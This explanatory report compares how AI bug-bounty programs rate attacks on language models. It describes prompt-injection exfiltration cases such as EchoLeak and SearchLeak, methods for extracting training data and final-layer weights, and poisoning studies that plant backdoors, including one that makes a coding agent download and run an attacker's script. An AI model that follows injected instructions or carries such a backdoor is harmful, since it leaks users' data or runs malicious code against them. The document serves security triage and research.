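If hidden instructions make the assistant answer in rhyme, all three vendors can reasonably ignore it. Their rules are less convincing when a false reply costs the employee money. For example, the assistant might report that a supplier has a new bank account, leading the employee to pay the next invoice to the attacker. Microsoft's table gives this flaw no severity because the attacker has changed only the assistant's output. The flaw doesn't clearly fit any of Google's eight categories either. Phishing enablement comes closest, but it requires persistent web code on a Google-branded site.

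OpenAI is more flexible in such cases and may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and there are specific steps for fixing it. A researcher could argue that the false bank details meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet if the only remedy is to make the model generally more resistant to prompt injection.

In some prompt injection attacks, the assistant's reply includes a link that sends private information to the attacker when an employee clicks it. Microsoft rates this as Important. Google's category for data exfiltration doesn't mention clicks, but it requires that the leak happen without the user's approval. An employee who clicks an innocent-looking link hasn't approved a leak. But if the assistant displays the information and asks whether to send it to an unknown address, a triager could reasonably decide that an employee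 who agrees has approved the leak.

OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time probably means that the assistant must produce the malicious link in at least half of the attempts, since the announcement refers to hijacking the agent. It would be difficult for OpenAI to measure how many employees would click the link.

If the assistant sends the information without the user clicking anything, Microsoft raises the rating to Critical. Google's category and OpenAI's requirements stay the same. Only Microsoft explicitly distinguishes leaks that need a click from those that don't, although the other two vendors can still consider the difference when they judge a report's impact.

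A prompt injection can make an assistant carry out an unauthorized change, such as adding a rule that forwards all future mail to the attacker. Google puts this in its highest category, above the theft of existing emails. Microsoft gives the two attacks the same rating if they need the same amount of user interaction. Google's ranking seems right for a forwarding rule, which keeps leaking mail until someone notices it. It seems wrong for many smaller changes, such as deleting a calendar entry, which most people would mind less than an attacker reading their medical emails.

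The vendors also limit which changes count. Microsoft requires a "privileged" action but doesn't define the term in its AI table. Google requires a clear security impact, and OpenAI requires "plausible and material harm" for harmful actions outside its specific categories. An injection that marks one email as read would probably meet none of these requirements.

The success rate could matter more than any of these differences. If the forwarding attack works once in ten attempts, Microsoft may give it a lower rating because it considers ease of exploitation, though its table sets no minimum success rate. OpenAI could reject a report of the same attack unless the researcher persuaded it to apply the exception for high-impact attacks.

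### EchoLeak and the zero-click rule

The best-known real case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an email containing instructions that Copilot would later follow, leaking sensitive information without the user clicking anything. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) attributes the flaw to poor isolation between material that Copilot should trust and material that it shouldn't. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

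EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms a CVSS score of 9.3 and a rating of Critical. Microsoft's June 2026 bug bar also prescribes Critical for zero-click theft of another user's data. EchoLeak came a year before that version, so its rating shows that the rule matches Microsoft's earlier judgment, but not that triagers follow the rule.

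The CVSS score depends on more than the absence of a click. Positive Technologies gives the full set of inputs. The attack works over the internet, is simple, and needs no privileges or user interaction. It causes a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity, and the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. For damage that spreads, the formula adds the impact value to the exploitability value, multiplies the sum by 1.08, and rounds up:

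- **As published, with no interaction:** 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.3, which is Critical.
- **If the victim had to click:** 1.08 × (4.72 + 2.84) = 8.2, which is High.

So a required click would have moved EchoLeak down one level on the CVSS scale, just as it would have on Microsoft's.

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a later flaw in the same product that could expose emails, calendar entries and files after a single click on a link. Under Microsoft's table, an attack that needs a click should be rated Important, but Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical, with a CVSS score of only 6.5, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

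Ease of exploitation may explain the higher rating. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so a careful employee had little reason to distrust it and security filters were unlikely to block it. After the click, the victim didn't have to type or approve anything. An attacker could have stolen one-time login codes and used them to break into other accounts. Microsoft describes its table as a guideline, and SearchLeak shows that whether an attack needs a click doesn't always decide its rating.

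SearchLeak, which required a click, scored 2.8 points lower on CVSS than EchoLeak, which did not. Adding a click to EchoLeak would have lowered its score by only 1.1 points. The remaining difference comes from other inputs, such as whether the damage spread to another component. News reports gave different scores for SearchLeak. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that the US government's National Vulnerability Database had scored it at 7.5, while The Next Web found 6.5 in both that database and Microsoft's own record.

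SearchLeak also shows a weakness in rating injections by their results. Varonis combined three flaws, none of which was enough to steal data alone. One let a link pass instructions to Copilot, another let part of the answer load before a safety filter had processed it, and the third let a trusted Bing service carry data to an outsider. A researcher who had found only the first flaw could have shown a manipulated answer, which gets no severity under Microsoft's table, even though fixing that flaw would have stopped the whole attack. Vendors that wait for a complete attack avoid many trivial reports, but they may also turn away someone who has found an important part of one.

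### What counts as a click

"Zero-click" is an imprecise term, because an attack that needs no click may still depend on something the victim does. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that began with a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini a routine question about their schedule. Gemini then read the invitation, summarized the victim's private meetings, and put the summary in a new calendar event. In some companies' configurations, the attacker could see that event.

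The victim never clicked on anything malicious, and SiliconANGLE described the theft as happening "without any direct user interaction". But the victim did have to use the assistant, as in many attacks on assistants that look up documents to answer a question. Microsoft's table gives "one or more clicks" as an example of user interaction and doesn't specify whether asking an ordinary question counts. A triager would rate a similar flaw in a Microsoft product as Important if they counted the question as interaction, and as Critical otherwise.

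Critical is the more sensible rating for an attack that only needs the victim to ask the assistant a question, because people buy assistants to ask them questions and the attacker can simply wait. Requiring a click on a strange link protects the victim more, since they might refuse, but a routine click to approve an action is a weaker safeguard. The programmer Simon Willison, writing in 2026 about coding agents that ask for permission before they act, warned that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't stay safe. Requiring one more approval offers little protection when the user has already given fifty that day.

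## Extracting training data, user inputs and model weights

To extract information, an attacker can open an ordinary account and question the model until its answers reveal a patient's file from the training data, another customer's question, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Unlike a prompt injection against someone else's assistant, this doesn't require a victim who is using the assistant.

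### Microsoft's ratings, row by row

These are Microsoft's ratings as of June 2026.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Highly Confidential or Confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
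| Attribute inference | A missing detail of a record the attacker partly knows | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | A copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Input extraction | What another user gave the model | Important | Low | Low |
| Model stealing | The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, or a good guess at one, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. Models usually assign higher probability to text from their training data than to new text, and the attacker looks for signs of this in the output. Confirming membership can be harmful in itself. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on the files of patients with HIV, anyone who confirms that a man's file was in the training data learns that he has HIV.

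Property inference reveals something about the whole dataset, such as the share of records that belong to a sensitive group. For example, a bank's competitor might learn what fraction of the bank's borrowers had defaulted. It doesn't expose any individual, which may be why Microsoft rates it no higher than Moderate.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record, perhaps a patient's name and age, and uses the model to infer the rest. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the record itself. Microsoft's example requires a "sufficiently accurate copy" that the attacker couldn't have made without access to the model. The two attacks get the same ratings, which makes sense because keeping the rest of the file secret does little for a patient whose diagnosis has leaked. Reconstruction is rated no higher than Important, even if the record contains payment data.

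Input extraction targets what other people type or paste into a model, such as a contract that a lawyer wants summarized. Microsoft rates it Important for more sensitive data but Low for General data, whereas it rates reconstruction of General training data Moderate. It doesn't explain the difference.

Microsoft's example of model stealing is an attacker who builds a "functionally equivalent copy" of a model using nothing but its responses.

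For researchers, the boundary between Moderate and Important matters most, because Microsoft normally closes Moderate cases without a fix. An attack that infers a patient's diagnosis is Important and should go to the product's engineers, while one that only confirms the patient's file was in the training data is Moderate and normally won't. At the HIV clinic, confirming that a patient's file was used also reveals the diagnosis, so a triager could justify either rating, and the choice might decide whether anyone repairs the model.

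### How sure the attacker has to be

An attack can sound accurate and still fail Microsoft's condition that the attacker be confident enough in the result.

Suppose a membership test flags 90% of the people whose records were in the training data and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. An attacker tries it on 1,000 people, 10 of whom were in the data. The test flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 108 people it flags, about 8%, were in the data. But if the attacker is interested in one person and already thinks there's a 50% chance that person was in the data, a positive result raises the probability to 90%. Microsoft doesn't specify how much the attacker may know beforehand, so two triagers could disagree about whether the same test qualifies.

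The condition also matters when a chatbot produces what looks like private data, because chatbots often invent plausible names and phone numbers. A researcher who submits one realistic address hasn't shown that an attacker could rely on it.

This differs from OpenAI's requirement that an injection work at least half the time. A high success rate isn't necessary if the attacker can recognize the successes. For example, an extraction attack might produce a real password once in a hundred attempts, and the attacker could find it by trying to log in with each output. Such an attack could reasonably meet Microsoft's condition.

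### Leaks that bypass the model

Microsoft applies its ordinary rules if the attacker gets the data without querying the model, for example by copying weights from a misconfigured storage account.

A flaw in Meta's AI chatbot let a user see other people's private prompts and the chatbot's responses without inferring anything from the model's answers. Sandeep Hodkasia, the founder of the security firm AppSecure, reported it in December 2024. Meta deployed a fix in January 2025 and paid him $10,000, according to *Meta fixes bug that could leak users' AI prompts and generated content* (2025). AppSecure explains that Meta's server didn't check whether a set of AI-generated images belonged to the person requesting it, so Hodkasia could retrieve a stranger's images and the prompt behind them by changing an identification number in the request.

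In a Microsoft product, this would be an access control flaw. Microsoft's examples of Critical flaws include missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data. If Hodkasia had instead gotten the model to reveal the same prompts, Microsoft would have rated the flaw Important at most.

Weights can leak this way too. In November 2024, The Hacker News (2024) reported on two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running custom models. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used them to gain unauthorized access, and found that deploying a poisoned model let them copy the other fine-tuned models through the cloud platform, without having to reconstruct them from their answers.

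The next table compares the ratings for the two routes, assuming that a triager rates the ordinary route using the access control row of Microsoft's online services table.

| What leaks | Data class | By querying the model | Through an access control flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training record or another user's input | Highly Confidential | Important | Critical |
| A training record or another user's input | Confidential | Important | Important |
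| Model weights | Highly Confidential | Critical | Critical |
| Model weights | Confidential | Critical | Important |
| Model weights | General | Important | Moderate |

So extracting the most sensitive personal data by querying the model gets a lower rating than obtaining it another way, while extracting weights classified only as Confidential gets a higher one. The lower rating for personal data may be due to the attacker's inability to choose a victim. The higher rating for weights is harder to justify, because an attacker who downloads the complete file from a badly protected server gets a better copy than one who reconstructs it from the model's answers.

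### System prompts

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. People have extracted system prompts from chatbots since the first ones appeared, often just by asking. Microsoft doesn't treat this as a vulnerability, however sensitive the information in the prompt is.

Microsoft's table gives no reason, but a good one is that developers should assume users will eventually see the system prompt, and keep secrets out of it. A model has to read its system prompt to follow it, and it can be tricked into repeating anything it has read. Extraction also reveals the developer's instructions rather than another customer's data.

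The argument is weaker when a developer ignores this advice and puts a password in the prompt. A triager might then treat its exposure as an ordinary leak, but a researcher can't rely on that, because Microsoft's exclusion covers every class of data.

Google's October 2023 criteria were more precise, accepting prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. This covers a password but not the usual instructions to be polite and concise. However, researchers can't tell whether a prompt contains sensitive information until they have extracted it.

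Mozilla's bug bounty program, 0din, has come to place less value on system prompt extraction. In July 2025, 0din gave it a starting severity of Low. By June 2026, 0din marked it "N/A" for many models, including four of Google's Gemini models and Apple's Foundation Models Framework. The entry for Cohere's Command R links to Cohere's documentation on system prompts, which suggests that 0din sees little point in paying for something the vendor discusses openly.

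### What Google, OpenAI and Meta accept

Google's 2023 criteria covered training data extraction only if it reconstructed verbatim training examples that leaked "sensitive, non-public information". Google also called this attack "membership inference", but Microsoft uses that term for merely confirming that a record was in the training data. Google's criteria did not list attribute or property inference.

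The eight categories in Google's 2025 program don't include training data extraction. A researcher who extracts someone's medical record could try reporting it as sensitive data exfiltration, which covers leaks without the user's approval. But the person in the record may never have used the product, so it is unclear whose approval would matter.

Google has always set demanding requirements for the theft of model weights. In 2023, the attacker had to extract the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025) reports that the 2025 category for model theft covers attacks that obtain "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters". Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* gives exposed Google APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use a service, as an example of how this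 could happen. This suggests that Google, unlike Microsoft, puts thefts by querying and thefts through ordinary security holes in the same category.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts reports of model outputs that return "proprietary information related to reasoning". The announcement doesn't define the phrase, but it probably refers to the hidden text in which a model works through a problem before answering, since a competitor could use that text to train a model. Microsoft's table has no row for such text because it isn't training data, weights or another user's input. OpenAI also accepts reports of vulnerabilities that expose its other proprietary information, a category broad enough to include weights. The announcement doesn't mention training data or system prompts.

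Meta opened its bug bounty to generative AI features in 2023. In 2024, it clarified that it welcomed reports of training data extraction, according to *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). The scope page still included them in April 2026. Meta wants reports of "integral privacy or security issues" with its language models, such as leaking training data through model inversion (working backward from a model's outputs to its data) or extraction. It doesn't distinguish between public and private training data, and it publishes no severity scale for these attacks. It considers impact, ease of exploitation and report quality, so researchers can't predict the rating.

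### Training data from ChatGPT, 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT for $200 in queries, or about two cents per passage.

Older attacks gave a model a few words of web text and let it continue. They failed against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT in the study, because its developers had trained it to hold conversations. Only 0.02% of its output matched known web text. The team then found that asking it to repeat one word forever got around this training. ChatGPT would repeat "poem" several hundred times and then drift into unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. The word "company" produced training data 164 times as often as "know".

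Nasr and colleagues suspect that long repetition has the same effect as the marker that separates documents during training. After that marker, a model starts a new document and ignores what came before.

OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so the team compared the model's outputs with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) matched exactly. The memorized passages included poems, code, and contact details from a person's email signature. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal information. When an output seemed to contain personal information, the information was real 85.8% of the time.

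The team found the attack on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI worked with them on a remedy. The attack is much less worthwhile against newer models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) calls it prohibitively expensive against Gemini and reports that GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word.

Models can still leak memorized training data. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that attackers can as much as double the risk of extraction by combining different prompts, model sizes and versions. This was true even when developers had removed duplicate texts from the training data, a common defense. A triager who tests one prompt on one model may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could extract.

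### One layer of a model, 2024

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the final layer's weights from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total.

To choose its next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers. The final layer is a table of weights, **W**, that turns this list into a score for each of the *l* tokens in the model's vocabulary:

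scores = **W** × (list of *h* numbers)

The vocabulary size, *l*, is much larger than the model's width, *h*. In the smallest LLaMA model, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096, so every set of 32,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. An attacker who collects the scores for more than *h* different prompts will find that each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can then count the independent sets to find *h* and use the patterns to recover the final layer.

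OpenAI's API showed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token. They then subtracted the bonus and repeated the process until they had scores for the whole vocabulary.

Extracting the final layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team measured only the width, which cost $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment in advance. It confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the team not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

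The stolen layer is a small part of a model (about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, or 2%, in the smallest LLaMA model), and the team saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. They also recovered **W** only up to an unknown transformation, so they had the right patterns but not the exact numbers in OpenAI's files. They proved that nobody can recover the exact numbers from the scores alone.

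OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack is an unusually good fit for a bug bounty because the companies could reduce the risk by restricting a feature, without retraining a model.

Attackers have since turned to distillation, a cruder method in which they collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* reports that Google's threat researchers warned of these "distillation attacks" in February 2026, and eWeek's *Hackers Try to Clone Google's Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes* describes one attempt. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities but not its weights, so it doesn't meet Google's definition of model theft. It also relies on legitimate access, so a bounty program has no particular flaw to fix.

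### Where the two experiments would land

The table shows how the programs would probably classify the two findings if a researcher reported them in the vendor's own product.

| Program | Public web text with personal details (Nasr and colleagues) | Width and final layer (Carlini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Low, if it counts as reconstruction at all | Critical if part of a confidential model counts, otherwise unclear |
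| Google, October 2023 | Out of scope, because the text was public | Layer out of scope because it isn't exact, width arguable |
| Google, October 2025 | No matching category | Not model theft, because it isn't complete |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Unclear | Probably accepted as proprietary information |
| Meta, April 2026 | Probably considered | Not mentioned |

Low seems a harsh rating for an attack that exposed the personal details of dozens of people, though Microsoft could point out that the details were already on the web. Its own example of reconstruction excludes records that an attacker could have copied without the model.

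But the team could confirm a passage only by finding it somewhere else, so every confirmed passage was public. They searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web. The model may have invented the other 344, or they may have included text from pages that had since disappeared or were never public. Only OpenAI could check them against its training data.

The general problem with rating training data reconstruction by the class of data is that outsiders can most easily prove the leaks that matter least. A fair triage team would search the training data for a researcher's unconfirmed outputs before choosing a rating, but none of the vendors promises to do this.

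The dispute over the stolen layer is about how much of a model an attacker must take. Microsoft describes model stealing as the ability to extract "the architecture or weights", and a model's width is part of its architecture. Under a literal reading, a researcher could earn a Critical rating by spending a dollar on queries. But Microsoft's example of a functionally equivalent copy suggests that the attacker must take more than one layer, since the last layer can't run as a model on its own. In its examples for system prompts and user inputs, Microsoft says that revealing part of the text is enough. It doesn't say this about models, so a triager would have some grounds for a lower rating.

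Google's 2023 requirement of exact weights had a different weakness, because many sets of weights can produce a model that behaves identically and is just as useful to a thief. Google could have told someone who had extracted an equivalent set for an entire model that the weights weren't exact. The 2025 wording avoids this problem by requiring complete parameters instead, but it also rules out partial thefts more clearly.

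OpenAI's rule fits this finding best. The company considered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo sensitive enough to keep out of the paper, which is strong evidence that it would treat the number as proprietary.

### Why Microsoft and Google rank weight theft differently

In October 2025, Google paid at most $5,000 for model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Microsoft rates the theft of confidential weights Critical. Neither company explains its choice in these rules.

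Google's focus on harm to users is one likely reason. Two Google employees, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, presented a poster on the program, *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026. Its abstract mentions data exfiltration and rogue actions "impacting user security" but not model theft. Microsoft's focus on harm to the business is, by contrast, a reason to treat model theft as serious, since few losses would hurt an AI company more than a competitor getting a copy of its best model.

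Google may have chosen this ranking because it expects a complete theft of its weights to come from a break-in at a data center or a stolen employee password, which are problems for its other security programs. The ranking doesn't necessarily mean that Google cares less about its weights. In 2023, it wrote that it gave "a high priority" to protecting models because they often include sensitive intellectual property.

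The companies' tables also cover different systems. Google's program is for generative AI products, whose models are too large to steal completely with known query attacks. Microsoft's table applies to all machine learning, including small classifiers. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier researchers had recovered entire small networks by querying them, so Microsoft's top rating could apply to a real attack.

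Microsoft has the stronger case on severity. A company can fix a flaw that leaks emails, but it can't take back stolen weights. The thief also gets whatever the model has memorized and can search for it without paying for queries or worrying about detection. Nasr and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the capacity of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, holds verbatim training text. By that reasoning, stealing a model trained on confidential records should rank at least as high as reconstructing one of those records, as it does in Microsoft's table.

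## Tampering with a model during training

Unlike extraction, which leaves a model unchanged, poisoning changes what the model learns, so that it later misbehaves for people who had no part in the attack. Bugcrowd gives training data poisoning its highest default priority. Microsoft once rated the worst cases Critical but has since dropped poisoning from its AI table, although recent experiments suggest that poisoning takes less effort than earlier researchers assumed.

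### The proof Microsoft required

In August 2023, Microsoft put two types of flaw in a category called model manipulation. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's architecture, training code or hyperparameters (settings such as the speed of learning). In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data before training starts. Microsoft put changes to the stored weights of a finished model under "Tampering", an older category for ordinary software.

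For both types, a researcher had to demonstrate an effect on the finished model that wouldn't exist without the poisoning. Microsoft's example was a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor inserted during training had to persist into the final model, and specific inputs had to set it off there. This was reasonable, because developers filter their training data and later training can weaken what a model learned earlier.

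Microsoft based severity on whom the poisoned model could harm. In 2023, cases that affected only the attacker were out of scope. By November 2024, Microsoft rated them Low, and rated poisoning Critical if the model's output reached or affected other users. This scale was even coarser than the one for prompt injection. A poisoned writing assistant would have been rated Critical whether it praised one brand of coffee in all users' letters or forwarded the letters to a criminal.

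### Why outsiders can rarely supply it

Someone testing a chatbot from outside sees only its answers. A strange answer may come from poisoned data or be an ordinary mistake. To show that poisoning caused the behavior, someone has to retrain the model without the suspect data and compare the two versions. Only the developer can do that for a large commercial model, and it is very expensive.

Backdoors are even harder to find, because an outsider doesn't know the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls detection "inherently challenging", since a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

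A researcher could plant poisoned text and wait for the next model. That might take many months, and in the meantime the researcher couldn't tell whether the developer had collected the text or filtered it out. Microsoft's Copilot bounty also requires the resulting vulnerability to work on the latest version of the product.

The experiment might also break the rules for testing. Microsoft tells researchers not to modify customer data or disrupt services. Those who find a flaw in its online services must stop and report it, and may not go beyond the initial proof of concept.

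Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can write to a folder of training data. To meet the 2023 standard for poisoning, they would have to corrupt the data and let Microsoft train on it, which would leave customers using a poisoned model. A responsible researcher would instead report the open folder as an access control flaw, which they can prove without any evidence about the model. Some of the most useful reports about poisoning may therefore never be labeled as poisoning.

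### The removal in September 2025

On September 16, 2025, Microsoft removed model manipulation from the award table for Copilot. The only reason given in the revision history of its *Copilot Bounty Program* is that the change was meant "to align with" the severity classification for AI systems. This doesn't explain why the classification no longer had the category. The June 2026 version of the classification has no entry for poisoning and no note about its removal.

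The category was presumably removed from the classification between November 2024 and September 2025. In April 2025, Microsoft's bounty program for its business applications Dynamics 365 and Power Platform still accepted model manipulation rated Critical or Important, according to WBU's *Microsoft now pays up to $30,000 for some AI vulnerabilities* (2025).

Since Microsoft hasn't published a reason, the following explanations are conjecture:

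- **Few usable reports.** Microsoft says that it updates the classification based on "trends identified through submitted cases". A category that demands proof outsiders can't supply probably attracted few valid cases.
- **A clash with the prompt injection rule.** In the June 2026 table, a prompt injection that only influences the output gets no severity. Under the old poisoning rule, the same manipulated answer would have been Critical if it reached other users. Removing the category ended the contradiction, though Microsoft could also have rewritten it.
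- **Coverage by older categories.** Microsoft may have decided that its rules for ordinary software were enough.
- **Models made by others.** The Copilot bounty sends flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. This might explain a change to the Copilot program, but the classification covers all of Microsoft's AI systems.

The older categories only partly cover poisoning. As of June 2026, Microsoft rates tampering Important in its Windows bug bar if it permanently changes important data in a common or default setup. Permanent changes that need a more specific setup are Moderate on servers, and temporary changes are Moderate or Low. No kind of tampering is rated Critical, so a poisoned model that harmed every customer would be rated Important at most.

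The Copilot bounty refers to Microsoft's tables for AI and online services, not the one for Windows. The online services table has no row for tampering. It does have one for improper access control, which would suit the open folder, but an attacker who publishes misleading web pages and waits for a developer to collect them hasn't bypassed any access control.

A lack of usable reports and the clash with prompt injection seem the more likely reasons. Microsoft is still interested in the subject. In November 2026, members of its security research and AI red teams published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues), which describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run malicious code.

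A researcher who finds a poisoned Microsoft model might still earn an award, but would have no published rating to rely on. Microsoft reserves the right to classify flaws that its table doesn't cover, and a report outside the Copilot bounty may qualify under its Standard Award Policy. Gallagher (2025), a vice president at Microsoft's security response center, also promised awards for vital security research that had no existing bounty, but that promise was about code, and it is unclear whether it extends to training data.

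### Poisoning under other rules

Microsoft's 2019 supplement described more ways to poison a model than any of its later tables, but it had no severity ratings. Marshall and colleagues gave the example of a company that trains its models on market prices from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the site and changes the prices, and the company has no way of noticing. The supplement also covered attackers who tamper with a public collection of models that others download and adapt, and dishonest suppliers whose algorithms secretly let them recover a customer's training data.

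These examples don't fit well into a bug bounty because the weakness is often in somebody else's system. In the market-price example, the website's owner has to fix the weakness, but the company that trained on the data suffers the damage. For severity levels, the supplement now refers readers to the newer classification, which no longer has a severity level for poisoning.

In October 2023, Google's bug bounty program accepted reports of two kinds of model manipulation. One was a backdoor that an attacker could reliably trigger in a model Google owned and operated. The other was tampering with training data to steer the output in a victim's session. Both qualified only if Google used the model's output to change the state of a victim's account or data.

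Google's current program has no category for poisoning, but it rates flaws by their effects, so the cause shouldn't matter. The table shows how the rules would probably apply if a researcher proved that a model was poisoned.

| What the poisoned model does | Microsoft (November 2024) | Google (October 2023) | Google (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a user's files | Critical | In scope | Rogue action (S1) |
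| Sends a user's emails to the attacker | Critical | Unclear, since the emails themselves don't change | Sensitive data exfiltration (S2) |
| Recommends the attacker's products to other users | Critical | Out of scope | No clear category |
| Produces gibberish for other users | Critical | Out of scope | Possibly cross-user denial of service (A6) |
| Misbehaves only for the attacker | Low | Out of scope | No clear category |

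Google's old condition excluded complaints about biased answers, which are easy to blame on poisoning and nearly impossible to trace. It also excluded attacks with one of the most plausible motives, making a chatbot favor a company's products, because such attacks wouldn't need to involve anyone's account.

### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. Larger models train on more data, so they seemed harder to poison. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind up to then.

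Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

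Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger word and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team wanted to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To test this, they gave each model 300 pieces of clean text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

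The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the same model would be about 155,000 documents of that length.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, when developers later adapt a trained model. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

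Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The main result therefore doesn't show what Microsoft asked for in 2023, an effect that lasts into the final model.

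### From planted text to a working backdoor

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the missing step. The researchers trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic". When it appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's website.

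The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. With an artificial trigger made of rare characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so such tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

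Models trained without the poisoned data never issued the malicious command, even when given the trigger. Microsoft used to require that comparison as proof, and the team could make it because they controlled the training.

Their main experiment used around 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents in the earlier study contained. The attack still occasionally succeeded against the largest model when they used about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the number in the earlier study. However, both teams put the poisoned text directly into the training data, and a real attacker would first have to get it there.

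In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments planted on web pages would end up in training data. They simulated the attack on saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Together, these figures give a 0.13% chance per page that a planted comment reaches the final dataset. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is a lot of work by hand but not for automated software.

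The two 2026 studies had different findings on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. When Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, larger models lost more of it in later training. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. The two teams planted very different behaviors, and all their models were small by commercial standards, so neither result establishes what would happen in a leading chatbot.

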